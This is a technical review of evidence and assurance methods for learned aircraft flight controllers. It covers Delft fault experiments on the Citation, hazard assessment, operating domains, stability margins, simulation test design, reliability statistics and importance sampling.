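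The MH-96 adjusted a few gains by a rule that engineers had written. It was not a neural network and had no training data, so the accident is not direct evidence of how networks extrapolate. A frozen policy cannot fail in the same way because it has no gains that change in flight. The MH-96 more closely resembles online adaptation, which also infers the right settings from the aircraft's recent behaviour. When a control surface is moving at its maximum rate or is against its stop, that behaviour is weak evidence of what a different gain would do.

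A frozen policy can still have the same mismatch between gain and dynamic pressure, for a different reason. Gavra and van Kampen's policies receive three tracking errors, three rotation rates and the angle of attack, but neither airspeed nor altitude, so they cannot reduce their gain directly when the dynamic pressure rises. The MH-96's good record also shows a limit of flight experience as evidence, because almost all of that record came from re-entries that began in a controlled attitude.

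### Fault experiments on the Cessna Citation

Three studies at Delft University of Technology trained neural policies on simulations of the university's undamaged Citation aircraft, then injected faults into the simulations. They report a normalised error, which is the average tracking error as a percentage of a reference range. The ranges differ (for sideslip, 5 degrees either way in one study and 1 degree in another), so the percentages are not comparable between studies.

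In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Flight Control*, Dally (2021) trained two policies with soft actor-critic. One turned an altitude error into a pitch command, and the other moved the elevator, ailerons and rudder. On the undamaged aircraft, the average error was 2.64%. The table shows how the frozen policies handled six faults.

| Fault | Result |
|---|---|
| Rudder jammed at 15 degrees | Steady errors of about 15 degrees in roll and 5 in pitch |
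| Aileron effectiveness cut by 70% | Tracking almost unchanged; aileron deflections more than doubled |
| Elevator travel limited to 2.5 degrees either way | Maximum pitch rate about halved |
| Elevator effect and pitch damping cut by 70% (tail damage) | Elevator deflection quadrupled; large pitch and altitude errors |
| Icing: maximum lift cut by 30%, extra drag | Airspeed 13% lower; altitude error of 20 metres |
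| Centre of gravity 0.25 metres further back | Constant pitch error; difficulty descending |

The aircraft stayed stable in all six cases. This is good evidence that a frozen policy can tolerate some changes that were absent from its training, though each result shows one controller flying one task. Dally also trained 27 pairs of policies under identical conditions, and only 26% of them kept the error below 5% on the undamaged aircraft. The fault results therefore describe a selected controller, and other successful runs might respond differently to the same damage.

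Dally then retrained the attitude policy on each fault, but in five of the six cases it performed no better than the original or did worse. With the elevator limited, for instance, the retrained policy commanded more travel than was available for over 10 seconds, and the altitude error doubled. Dally attributes the poor results to the difficulty of learning on a damaged aircraft when the training process was already unreliable.

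Gavra and van Kampen tried to gain tolerance through variety. Their method, SERL (Safety-Informed Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning), trains a population of 10 or 50 policies alongside one policy trained by TD3, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In each generation every policy flies the task, and the method keeps the ones with the highest total reward. It produces new policies in two ways:

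- Crossover trains a new network to imitate two parents, copying in each state the parent whose action the critic rates higher.
- Mutation adds random changes to a parent's weights. The changes are smaller for weights that strongly affect its actions in dangerous states, meaning those with an angle of attack of at least 11 degrees or a bank of at least 60.

The mutation rule makes dangerous behaviour less likely to appear, but Gavra and van Kampen acknowledge that it gives no safety guarantee.

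The tests compared SERL with a separately trained TD3 policy in normal flight, under six faults and under three other changes. The faults were icing, a rearward shift in the centre of gravity, ailerons limited to 1 degree, an elevator limited to 2.5 degrees, elevator effectiveness at 30% of normal and a rudder jammed at 15 degrees. The other changes were faster flight, much higher flight, and sensor noise with a gust. SERL tracked better in nine of the ten cases. With the ailerons limited, its error was 45% lower than TD3's because its gentler commands stayed within the remaining travel. With reduced elevator effectiveness, its error was only 6.4% lower, and the difference was not statistically significant.

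With the rudder jammed, TD3's error was 6.1% lower than that of the 50-policy version of SERL and 16.5% lower than that of the 10-policy version. Gavra and van Kampen suggest that losing a whole control channel removes much of the variety that the population of policies had developed. At 10,000 metres and the training speed, where dynamic pressure is about 40% of its training value, the 50-policy version's error was 60% higher than in normal flight.

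The comparison gives SERL two advantages. Its 50-policy version trained on five million simulated steps, while TD3 trained on one million. Gavra and van Kampen also picked the best policy in the population separately for each case, after seeing how all of them performed. A pilot or flight computer would have to choose the right policy while the aircraft was already damaged. The result therefore shows that the population often contains a suitable policy, but not that an aircraft could find it in time. Gavra and van Kampen name a method for making that choice as the next step.

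Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's hybrid avoids this choice by adapting a single policy. A frozen network produces a first set of commands, and one trainable layer, updated online by IDHP, converts them into the final elevator, aileron and rudder commands. Without the frozen network, IDHP could not stabilise the aircraft even in normal flight.

The "uncertainty-aware" part of the design concerns training. The critic estimates a spread of possible returns as well as their average, and the policy maximises

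Q + μ·σ

where Q is the average return, σ is its standard deviation and μ sets the attitude to risk. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia chose a positive μ, which favours actions with uncertain outcomes, because it gave lower tracking errors. An earlier study by Homola, Li and van Kampen had found a cautious version best under faults. In either version, σ shapes the policy during training and does not warn that the aircraft has entered unfamiliar conditions.

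The table gives the total normalised error in five conditions. The "plain" policy comes from ordinary soft actor-critic.

| Condition | Plain, frozen | Uncertainty-aware, frozen | Plain with IDHP | Uncertainty-aware with IDHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 6.30% | 8.30% | 2.18% | 2.64% |
| Elevator limited to 2.5 degrees | 8.56% | 9.73% | 6.81% | 5.99% |
| Rudder jammed at 15 degrees | 71.84% | 67.07% | 35.74% | 28.68% |
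| Tail effectiveness cut by 30% | 8.68% | 11.96% | 3.42% | 4.13% |
| Icing | 6.83% | 8.92% | 2.45% | 2.94% |

Adding IDHP reduced the error in every row. The benefit of the uncertainty-aware training is less clear, since the plain policy was more accurate in four of the five conditions when frozen and in three of the five with IDHP. However, the uncertainty-aware hybrid moved the controls more smoothly and performed best when the elevator kept only 10% of its effectiveness. In that test, online adaptation worsened the plain policy's tracking, and a third hybrid, built on another variant of soft actor-critic, drove its controls to their limits and lost control of the aircraft.

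The low icing errors are misleading. The aircraft steadily lost speed and height because the controller did not command thrust, and tracking worsened as the simulation went on. A controller can hold its commanded attitude accurately while the aircraft slows towards a stall, so fault tests also need limits on airspeed, altitude and angle of attack.

Average errors also hide the worst outcome when they exclude scenarios in which the controller failed. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia compared ten settings of the uncertainty-aware hybrid across 11 scenarios. In the scenario with an inverted elevator (b = −1), five settings and the frozen policy lost control. The setting finally chosen kept control, but its average error was 26.2%, compared with 9.4% for the frozen policy, whose average excluded this scenario. Losing control therefore improved the score, so a fair comparison has to report losses of control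 separately.

Two further details weaken the claim that the hybrid handles unforeseen faults. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia chose the settings using the same fault scenarios on which the hybrid was later tested, so those results are not an independent test. The final design also has little margin in its learning rates, which set the size of each online update. It uses 0.05 for the policy and 0.1 for the critic, and in a search on one of the hybrids, failures rose sharply when either rate exceeded those values.

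All three studies focus on faults in the airframe and control surfaces. Dally's study and Gavra and van Kampen's study also added realistic sensor noise and small biases, which had little effect. The largest bias in Dally's test was about 0.2 degrees, so the test doesn't show how the controller would behave if a sensor stuck or failed.

### Would learning reduce loss-of-control accidents?

Researchers often justify this work by citing fatal accidents in which crews lose control in flight. According to Dally, loss of control accounted for 61% of deaths in commercial flight accidents between 2009 and 2018. Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia cites the International Air Transport Association's figure of 47% of fatal accidents between 2014 and 2023. Gavra and van Kampen state that more autonomous aircraft controllers will reduce the number of crashes.

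The statistics show that loss of control is a serious problem, but not how much of it a learned controller could prevent. Loss of control has many causes, including disorientation, stalls in undamaged aircraft, ice and mechanical failure. A better inner control loop helps only if the aircraft is still recoverable and its sensors and actuators still provide enough information and force. To estimate the benefit, researchers would have to replay real accidents with the new controller and count both the recoveries and any new accidents it caused.

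In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, rejects the argument from accidents. He observes that any assurance about a damaged aircraft must rest on assumptions about the damage, and he considers it almost impossible to state useful ones. For example, an aircraft might lose any part of any one surface, and the part might come off cleanly or remain attached and flap. Outside the stated assumptions, engineers can offer only simulations, which he regards as weak assurance. He concludes that engineers might as well assume the aircraft is undamaged.

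Rushby also disputes the case for adaptive control that its supporters draw from past accidents. They cite the DC-10 at Sioux City, whose crew steered with engine thrust after losing all hydraulic power, and the Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh whose rudder swung to its limit. In both cases he would prefer a better aeroplane to adaptive control. For unusual attitudes, he suggests adding an outer loop that can fly aerobatic recoveries and leaves the primary controls unchanged. Learning could still have a role in that loop, as in the simulated spin recoveries described earlier.

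Rushby's objection has less force against a limited claim, such as stable flight with at least 30% of normal elevator effectiveness, than against a promise to handle whatever happens, because engineers can state the limited condition and test across it. Most of the faults in the Delft studies are limited in this way, changing one or a few numbers in the model and leaving the rest of the aircraft intact. The experiments therefore support claims about particular losses of effectiveness at particular flight conditions, with working sensors. They provide little evidence about a torn, flapping surface, which changes the aerodynamics from moment to moment.

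## Setting requirements and deciding how much authority to give the controller

Before engineers can test a controller, they must decide which requirements it has to meet. The requirements depend on what happens if the controller fails, what conditions it will fly in and how far it can move the controls.

### Functional hazard assessment

A safety assessment starts with what a system does, before how it works. In a functional hazard assessment, engineers list the system's functions and ask what would happen if each one stopped, gave a wrong output or acted too late. They classify the effects on the aircraft and the people aboard, and the most severe effect sets the development assurance level. Under FAA guidance, they look for failures of the whole aeroplane, each system and each piece of equipment.

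*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) assesses a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the runway centreline after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's sideways offset and heading, and a flight management system turns the estimates into steering commands. The paper classifies both lost steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, which calls for Level A. Its worksheet lists a failure separately for each flight phase in which its severity differs.

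They also trace failures down to the network. Image noise or tilt that was absent from training can produce a wrong estimate. If the inputs change more fundamentally, for instance after a sensor update, a filter may reject them, leaving the network with no output. Replacing a wrong output with a missing one improves safety only where losing the function is the less severe failure, and in this system both are catastrophic.

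The next table illustrates the method for a learned controller with full command of a large aeroplane's elevators. The classifications are plausible examples, not those of a real aircraft.

| Failure (illustration) | Phase | Likely effect | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost, with a warning | Cruise | Crew flies by hand, with more work | Major | C |
| Lost, with a warning | Landing flare | Crew has a second or two to take over | Hazardous | B |
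| Wrong: slow drift in pitch | Cruise | Crew notices and corrects the altitude | Minor | D |
| Wrong: full nose-down command | Approach | Aircraft hits the ground before the crew can respond | Catastrophic | A |
| Late: 100 milliseconds of extra delay | Landing flare | Pitch oscillation close to the ground | Catastrophic | A |

The controller needs Level A, although most of the listed failures are less severe. A second example covers the inlets of a twin-engined supersonic aircraft.

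| Failure (illustration) | Phase | Likely effect | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost: ramps and doors stop moving | Supersonic cruise | Crew slows to subsonic speed | Major | C |
| Wrong: uneven flow into one engine | Take-off | Surge; crew continues on the other engine | Major | C |
| Late: bypass doors lag behind a throttle cut | Deceleration | Unstart or surge on one side | Hazardous | B |
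| Wrong: one inlet unstarts | Supersonic cruise | Sudden loss of thrust on one side and a sharp yaw | Hazardous | B |
| Wrong: both inlets unstart together | Supersonic cruise | Most thrust lost; possible loss of control | Catastrophic | A |

If both inlets run the same network, one training flaw can unstart both at once. A duplicate controller protects against a broken computer but not against a flaw both copies share.

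### Stating the operating domain

Each requirement applies within an operating domain. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) sorts the domain's variables into three groups: the environment (wind, temperature, ice), the aircraft's operation (altitude, Mach number, angle of attack) and the health of the system (wear, failed sensors, damaged surfaces). The domain for a business jet's pitch controller might, for example, cover speeds from 170 to 330 knots, altitudes from sea level to 40,000 feet and aircraft masses from 11,000 to 16,000 kilograms. It would also need limits on turbulence, centre of gravity, actuator wear, and sensor delay and bias.

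The real domain usually fills only part of the box that these ranges describe. For example, an indicated airspeed of 330 knots is ordinary at low altitude, but at 40,000 feet it would be slightly faster than sound.

Combinations of conditions can be more dangerous than any single extreme. At 1 Hz, the Citation II's measurement delay adds 32 degrees of phase lag, and its elevator rate limit adds 34 degrees for a 6-degree command. A loop with a 45-degree phase margin remains stable with either lag alone but not with both. A specification that lists delay and command size separately would not cover this case, and neither would a test programme that varies one at a time.

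A domain can also be wrong because it omits a variable or sets a range too narrowly. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off function specified for speeds up to Mach 0.4. Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that during take-off, so the limit in service would need to be nearer Mach 0.5. They use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the stated ranges but would fall outside the domain if its description included a missing variable. For a pitch controller, the missing variable could be ice.

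In the same example, the function must work at airports as low as 1,300 feet below sea level, but there is too little take-off data from such airports to train on, so Kaakai and colleagues restrict the network to altitudes of zero and above. Something other than the network has to handle the airports below sea level.

No test programme can cover every combination of variables. Ten variables at ten levels each make 10¹⁰ (ten billion) combinations. Simulating ten seconds of flight for each would take about 3,200 years in real time, or just over three years on a simulator running a thousand times faster, and would try only one command and one gust pattern per combination. Testing only the corners, where every variable is at its minimum or maximum, takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs, but a network that passes all of them can still fail between the corners.

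### Degrees of authority

Engineers can reduce what they have to show by limiting what the network can do. The table compares four arrangements.

| Role of learning | Evidence it removes | Evidence it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes a conventional law at design time | Any proof about a network in flight | None beyond the usual checks on gains and schedules |
| Adjusts the commands given to an autopilot | Proof that the network can stabilise the aircraft | Proof that every permitted sequence of commands is safe |
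| Adds a clipped correction to a conventional law | Proof of what the network does in each state | Proof that the conventional law tolerates any correction within the clip |
| Commands the actuators alone | The separate analysis of a conventional law | Proof about the network across the whole domain, at the level of its worst failure |

When learning is used to tune gains at design time, engineers can check the resulting gains like any others, so they do not have to trust the training. The controller can do only what the conventional formula allows. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* also cites designs in which learning continues to adjust a parameter of a conventional law during flight. Those networks have authority, because a bad parameter can destabilise the loop.

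A clipped correction has the form

u = u_c + clip(u_L, −m, m)

where u_c is the conventional command, u_L is the network's output and m is the limit. If m is 1 degree of elevator, engineers can treat the network as an unknown disturbance of up to 1 degree. They must then show that the aircraft stays safe under the worst such disturbance, including one that oscillates at the loop's most sensitive frequency. A steep network can still cause a small limit cycle, because the clip limits its size without preventing it. The clip also limits the benefit: a 1-degree correction is little help when damage calls for 5 degrees more elevator.

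The F-18 spin-recovery design in *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering* shows how easily such a guarantee weakens. Its stability proof requires

ζε > δ̄ + d̄

where ε is the constant part of the conventional law's gain, ζ scales that law, δ̄ is the largest error that the policy can introduce and d̄ is the largest outside disturbance. But the policy's output can span the elevator's whole travel, from −25 to +10 degrees. This makes δ̄ large and may leave the conventional law too little travel to overcome a bad command. The design also sets ζ to zero when the angle errors are below 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees), and there the inequality cannot hold. In that region the safety case rests on observations that the policy behaves well.

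The simulated results are still encouraging, though they all come from one training run. The policy alone reached the target angle of attack fastest. The combination was almost as quick and moved the control surfaces much more smoothly than the policy alone, while the conventional law took 8 to 10 seconds longer to reach the target. The paper suggests giving the policy less authority near the stall, but spin recovery takes place beyond the stall, so this would limit the policy where the paper found it most useful.

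In *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, Iscan and Temiz (2026) let a learned supervisor adjust an autopilot's commanded airspeed, altitude and heading, but not control the actuators directly. The supervisor chooses from a short list of changes that always includes "no change". In simulation, the average path error fell from 338.6 metres to 44.8, mostly because of improvement in the scenarios that the autopilot handled worst. However, airspeed error rose, and low airspeed can lead to a stall even when every command is within bounds. Some of the gain may come from an energy-management routine that the plain autopilot lacked. The simulated aircraft also weighed only 1.56 kilograms and flew at 140 metres per second, much faster than normal for its size, so the results are weak evidence about larger aircraft.

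A limit on each command does not limit the total effect, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. Its automatic trim function, MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser and activated on both of the flights that crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Bellamy (2019) reports that the assessment of MCAS assumed the pilot would respond to a mistaken activation within four seconds, in which time the stabiliser, moving at 0.27 degrees per second, would travel only slightly more than 1 degree. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the crews had not acted as Boeing assumed, and that updates to the hazard assessment had not kept pace with changes to MCAS. The FAA (2022) later listed the function's trim authority and its repeated commands as separate safety issues. MCAS was conventional software, but the same arithmetic applies to a learned correction, so engineers need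 to limit the correction's rate, duration and repetition as well as its size.

### Acceptance criteria

Control engineers customarily ask for a 45-degree phase margin and a gain margin of 6 decibels, which means the loop's gain can double before the loop becomes unstable. A control surface's effect grows with the square of airspeed, so flying about 41% faster with the same policy doubles the gain. Neumark's faster flight condition, which roughly doubled the elevator's effect, would use up the whole gain margin.

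For a network, a testable version of this criterion is that the linearised loop has a gain margin of at least 6 decibels and a phase margin of at least 45 degrees at every steady flight condition in the operating domain. *On the stability analysis of deep neural network representations* (2018) calculated linear stability margins and delay margins for networks that controlled a simulated hovering quadcopter. Among networks with more than one hidden layer, the margins showed no relation to the architecture. Engineers therefore cannot secure a margin by choosing a network size, and have to measure it again after each retraining.

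Separate margins can also mislead. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, point out that a loop can have large gain and phase margins and still become unstable when both change slightly at once. They use the disk margin, which allows for simultaneous changes. In its symmetric form, a disk of size α guarantees stability for any gain factor between

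(2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α).

A value of 0.83 guarantees a 45-degree phase margin and lets the gain rise by a factor of 2.4. Junnarkar and colleagues also build the requirement into training. If a learning step produces a network that violates the requirement, their method replaces it with a nearby network that provably meets the requirement. They demonstrated this on a simulated flexible rod on a cart, a much simpler system than an aircraft.

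Margins describe small movements, so engineers also need criteria for larger ones. For example, they might require that, after any pitch command of up to 5 degrees, the aircraft settle to within 5% of the command in 3 seconds, overshoot by at most 20% and keep control activity below 0.1 radians per second. They specify the size of the command because the elevator's rate is limited.

Handling qualities are harder to reduce to a calculation. Test pilots fly a set task and rate the aircraft from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable) on the Cooper-Harper scale. The US military standard MIL-STD-1797A supplements such opinions with numerical limits grouped into three levels, which are unrelated to assurance levels. Level 1 means that the aircraft is satisfactory for its task. One of the measures is the control anticipation parameter,

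CAP ≈ ω² / [(V/g)·(1/T)]

where ω is the natural frequency of the aircraft's quick pitching motion, V is airspeed, g is gravitational acceleration and T is a time constant that relates pitch to flight path. It compares the initial pitch acceleration with the extra g-force that follows. Pilots tend to find an aircraft with a low value sluggish and one with a high value twitchy.

### The Citation X study

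*Nonlinear adaptive longitudinal controller and flight qualities validation for a business aircraft* (Andrianantara, Ghazi and Botez, 2026) applies these criteria to a controller that adapts in flight. It controls the pitch rate of a simulated Cessna Citation X, a larger and faster jet than the Citation II. A conventional controller with fixed gains provides the baseline. An online estimator updates a local model of the aircraft, and a network with 30 hidden units corrects the remaining errors by changing its weights. The controller is designed to follow a reference model that the designers chose to meet Level 1.

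The table gives the results for 64 cruise conditions, from 5,000 to 40,000 feet and from 170 to 330 knots.

| Measure | Requirement | Reference model | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping ratio | 0.3–2 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Natural frequency (rad/s) | Assessed through CAP | 4 | 4.31–5.27 |
| Settling time (s) | Under 3 | 1.22 | 1.00–1.85 |
| Overshoot | None stated | 21% | 6–28% |

The range 0.3–2 matches the military standard's damping limits, so the paper probably mislabels it as a frequency requirement, which every result would fail. CAP was also within Level 1 at all 64 conditions. Andrianantara and colleagues report that the controller kept Level 1 qualities in a 40-metre-per-second tailwind gust, in moderate turbulence and with half the elevator's effectiveness lost. Their earlier paper, *Flying Qualities Assessment for Nonlinear Adaptive Control Validation* (2025), also reports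 Level 1 results for roll and yaw motions.

Few studies of learned controllers offer results this specific and measurable across such a wide range of speeds and altitudes. But the 64 conditions vary only speed and altitude. Every simulation used a mass of 15,000 kilograms and the same centre of gravity, and none covered approach or landing. The study reports no gain or phase margins for the complete adaptive loop. Its stability proof leaves out the actuator, although the simulation includes one with a rate limit of 20 degrees per second. Andrianantara and colleagues acknowledge that a full assessment of handling qualities needs pilots in a simulator.

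Online adaptation makes the measurements harder to interpret. The network's weights start from zero and change during flight, so a step response describes the controller only at the stage of adaptation when it was measured. Faster learning and a higher network gain improved tracking in calm air but could make the controller diverge in gusts or turbulence. The study's short simulations do not show how the controller would respond after an hour of rough air.

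## Testing in simulation and how much it can prove

Most of the evidence about learned controllers comes from simulation, where a crash does no damage and engineers can repeat a gust exactly. How much the evidence proves depends on the number of runs, how engineers choose the conditions, and how closely the simulator matches the aircraft.

### The order of a test campaign

Engineers usually begin with fixed manoeuvres, such as step commands, reversals and climbing turns, first in calm air and then in set winds. For example, Iscan and Temiz flew each version of their autopilot through the same tight turns, racetrack circuits and low-altitude recoveries, with the same crosswinds, gusts and turbulence, so any difference in the results came from the controller.

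In a parameter sweep, the tester raises one disturbance until the controller fails. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) automates this for small drones by stepping up the gust strength or the payload. As the payload grew, a controller without adaptation got much worse, while two adaptive ones kept high success rates. A sweep measures how far normal operation is from failure, but only for one disturbance at a time.

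Monte Carlo simulation tests combinations of conditions by random sampling. For each run, the aircraft's mass, the wind, the sensor errors and every other variable are drawn from probability distributions that should match those in service. Random draws can cluster and leave gaps, so when runs are few, engineers often prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many equally likely intervals as there are runs and samples each interval once.

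A directed search uses earlier results to choose the next test. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) applies one to a learned controller that spins a reversing car to face forwards. The search tests the corners and edges of the box of test conditions. Where one end of an edge passes and the other fails, it tests points between them to locate the failure boundary. A box with ten variables has 5,120 edges. With 64 levels per variable, halving the interval each time takes about six runs per edge, for a total of at most about 31,000 runs. The paper acknowledges that nonlinear effects can still cause failures inside the box.

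### A learned emergency descent

Raz, Nolan and colleagues, in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, applied several of these methods to one policy, which guides a simulated high-speed passenger vehicle. The vehicle has no thrust, starts at 3 kilometres per second and must descend from an altitude of 30 kilometres to 3 kilometres as fast as possible. Once a second, the policy receives the time, altitude, speed and flight-path angle and commands one of 11 angles of attack between −20 and +20 degrees.

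| Disturbance | Result |
|---|---|
| One starting value changed at a time, by up to 30% | Failures only from high starting altitudes |
| Starting values varied by Latin hypercube sampling, 50 missions | All succeeded only with variations of up to 5% in altitude, 10% in flight-path angle or 20% in speed |
| Command overridden for 5 seconds | Harmless in the first 20 seconds; failure after 25 |
| Random error in the angle of attack | Harmless up to 2 degrees; a failure with errors of up to 4 |
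| False altitude reading for 10 seconds | Small errors harmless in the first 20 seconds; failure between 20 and 40 |
| Random false altitude readings for 5 seconds | Some caused failure |

The policy succeeded every time only when it started within about 1.5 kilometres of the nominal altitude, even though training drew starting altitudes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 kilometres. About three-quarters of the training starts lay outside that range. The failure with 4-degree errors appeared only after 1,000 runs, so a 50-run test would probably have missed it.

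Raz and colleagues also calculated the optimal descent, which takes 27.1 seconds. The policy took 35.5 seconds, or 31% longer, because it dived less steeply at first. The comparison slightly favours the optimal solution, which could change the angle continuously. It is still useful because a pass-or-fail test would not show how far the policy falls short of the optimum. Engineers can make this comparison only for problems simple enough to solve by other means.

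### The rule of three

Fifty successes in 50 missions prove less than they seem to. Suppose a controller fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a controller completes 50 simulated missions without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 6% on its failure rate, so the true rate could be as high as one in 17.

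For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years. A single failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of hours tested. If engineers then retrain the policy, they have to restart the count of hours, because retraining can change the network's behaviour everywhere.

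Measuring a failure rate takes more samples than showing that it is below a limit. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that estimating a probability of 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes about 10ʳ⁺² samples, so a failure rate of one in a billion would take about 100 billion.

If 1,000 processors each simulate flight 1,000 times faster than real time, they can simulate three billion hours of flight in 3,000 hours, or 125 days. That speed is feasible for a small policy and a simple flight model, but not for a detailed flow simulation of an inlet.

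The simulator's accuracy and the choice of test conditions then limit what the tests can prove. Suppose the simulator leaves out a kind of icing that aircraft meet once in 100,000 hours, and the policy loses control in one in 100 of those encounters. The failure rate from icing alone is 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the target, and no number of simulated hours would reveal it. Similarly, if severe turbulence is ten times as common in service as in the simulation, the simulation will underestimate the rate of failures from turbulence by a factor of ten.

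### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that testing could never measure the level of reliability that life-critical software requires. A software flaw is present from the start, but the inputs in flight are unpredictable, so failures occur as if at random. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission means one failure in about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single test copy would run for 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years to produce the first failure.

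Butler and Finelli doubted that faster testing would help, because real-time software tends to use all its computer's power and checking each answer takes extra time. This part of their argument no longer holds for small learned policies. For example, a modern processor can compute a command from Neumark's network in microseconds, and the network issues one only every hundredth of a second.

They also rejected reliability growth models, which predict reliability from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input to 0.0008 over the first six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take 340,000 years. The method suits learned controllers even less, because a network has no separate bugs to remove.

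Their last criticism was of redundancy, in which several separately written programs vote. If each of three programs fails once in a million inputs, and they fail independently, two or more fail together only about three times in 10¹² inputs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A long test can't settle whether failures are independent either, because if joint failures occur once in ten million hours, 100 years of testing will probably show none. Engineers have little reason to expect independent failures from policies that differ only in their random starting weights, since those policies share a simulator and a reward.

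Butler and Finelli saw two options: accept a much lower reliability requirement, or stop trying to measure reliability by experiment. Civil aviation has largely chosen the second for software, relying on development assurance instead.

Others were more hopeful about measuring software reliability. Schneidewind (1997), in *Reliability Modeling for Safety-Critical Software*, reported that reliability predictions, combined with risk analysis and rules for when to stop testing, can increase trust in the Space Shuttle's flight software. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in all, and that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, was closer to Butler and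 Finelli and concluded that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically.

Increasing trust, or measuring reliability in one suitable case, falls well short of demonstrating a failure rate as low as one per billion hours. Faster computers have weakened Butler and Finelli's estimates of test time, but their conclusion still holds because simulated hours can replace real ones only if the simulator is accurate. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend designing the system from the start so that mathematical proof is manageable and few components interact.

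### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by making it common in the simulation and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the true probability density of a condition x, and q(x) the density that the tester samples from instead. The estimate from N runs is

P = (1/N) · Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that fail.

Suppose a policy loses control only in upward gusts more than four standard deviations above the mean. The probability of such a gust is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, and ordinary random sampling needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it to within 10%. If the tester instead shifts the bell curve of gusts so that it is centred on four standard deviations above the mean, half the runs fail. To correct for the shift, each failure is weighted by exp(8 − 4x), where x is the gust's size in standard deviations above the mean. The weight is 0.00034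 for a gust of four standard deviations and 0.000006 for a gust of five. This method needs only about 450 runs for the same accuracy.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the policy also fails in equally strong downward gusts, the shifted bell curve will practically never produce such a gust. The estimate will then be half the true value, and nothing in the results will show the error. *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to map simulation outcomes onto a simple bell curve, where separate groups of failures are easier to find. Across test cases that included a simulated F-16 whose automatic system has to pull it out of a dive, the mapping improved the coverage of failures and reduced the number of samples needed.

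Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn the estimate into a guaranteed bound. They draw a share α of the samples from the suspected failure region and the rest from the normal distribution of conditions, so that no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

Z + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7W·ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

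where Z is the estimate and V the variance of the weighted results. In a simulated car-braking task, the bound closed in on the true failure probability roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for a standard binomial bound. They also applied the method to a quadrotor's flight controller.

The last term limits what the method can certify. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this term is about 17/N even if no run fails, whereas the rule of three gives 3/N. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion therefore takes more runs with this bound than with plain testing. The bound has an advantage when failures are common enough to turn up in the tests.

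### Adaptive stress testing

A flight is a sequence of disturbances, and several moderate gusts in a row can be more dangerous than one extreme gust. Suppose a policy loses control after either one gust of five standard deviations or three successive gusts of 2.5 standard deviations each. If gust sizes follow a bell curve, the log-probability density of a gust of size x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The single gust contributes −12.5 and the three smaller ones contribute −9.4 in total, so the series is about 23 times as likely.

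Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely such sequence. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the search as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the disturbances. At each step, the learner's reward is the log-probability of the disturbance it chose. It also gets a large bonus if the system fails, or a penalty based on how far the run was from failure if it does not. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one found. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that if a simulator is too complex to control directly, the learner chooses the seeds of the simulator's random-number generators instead.

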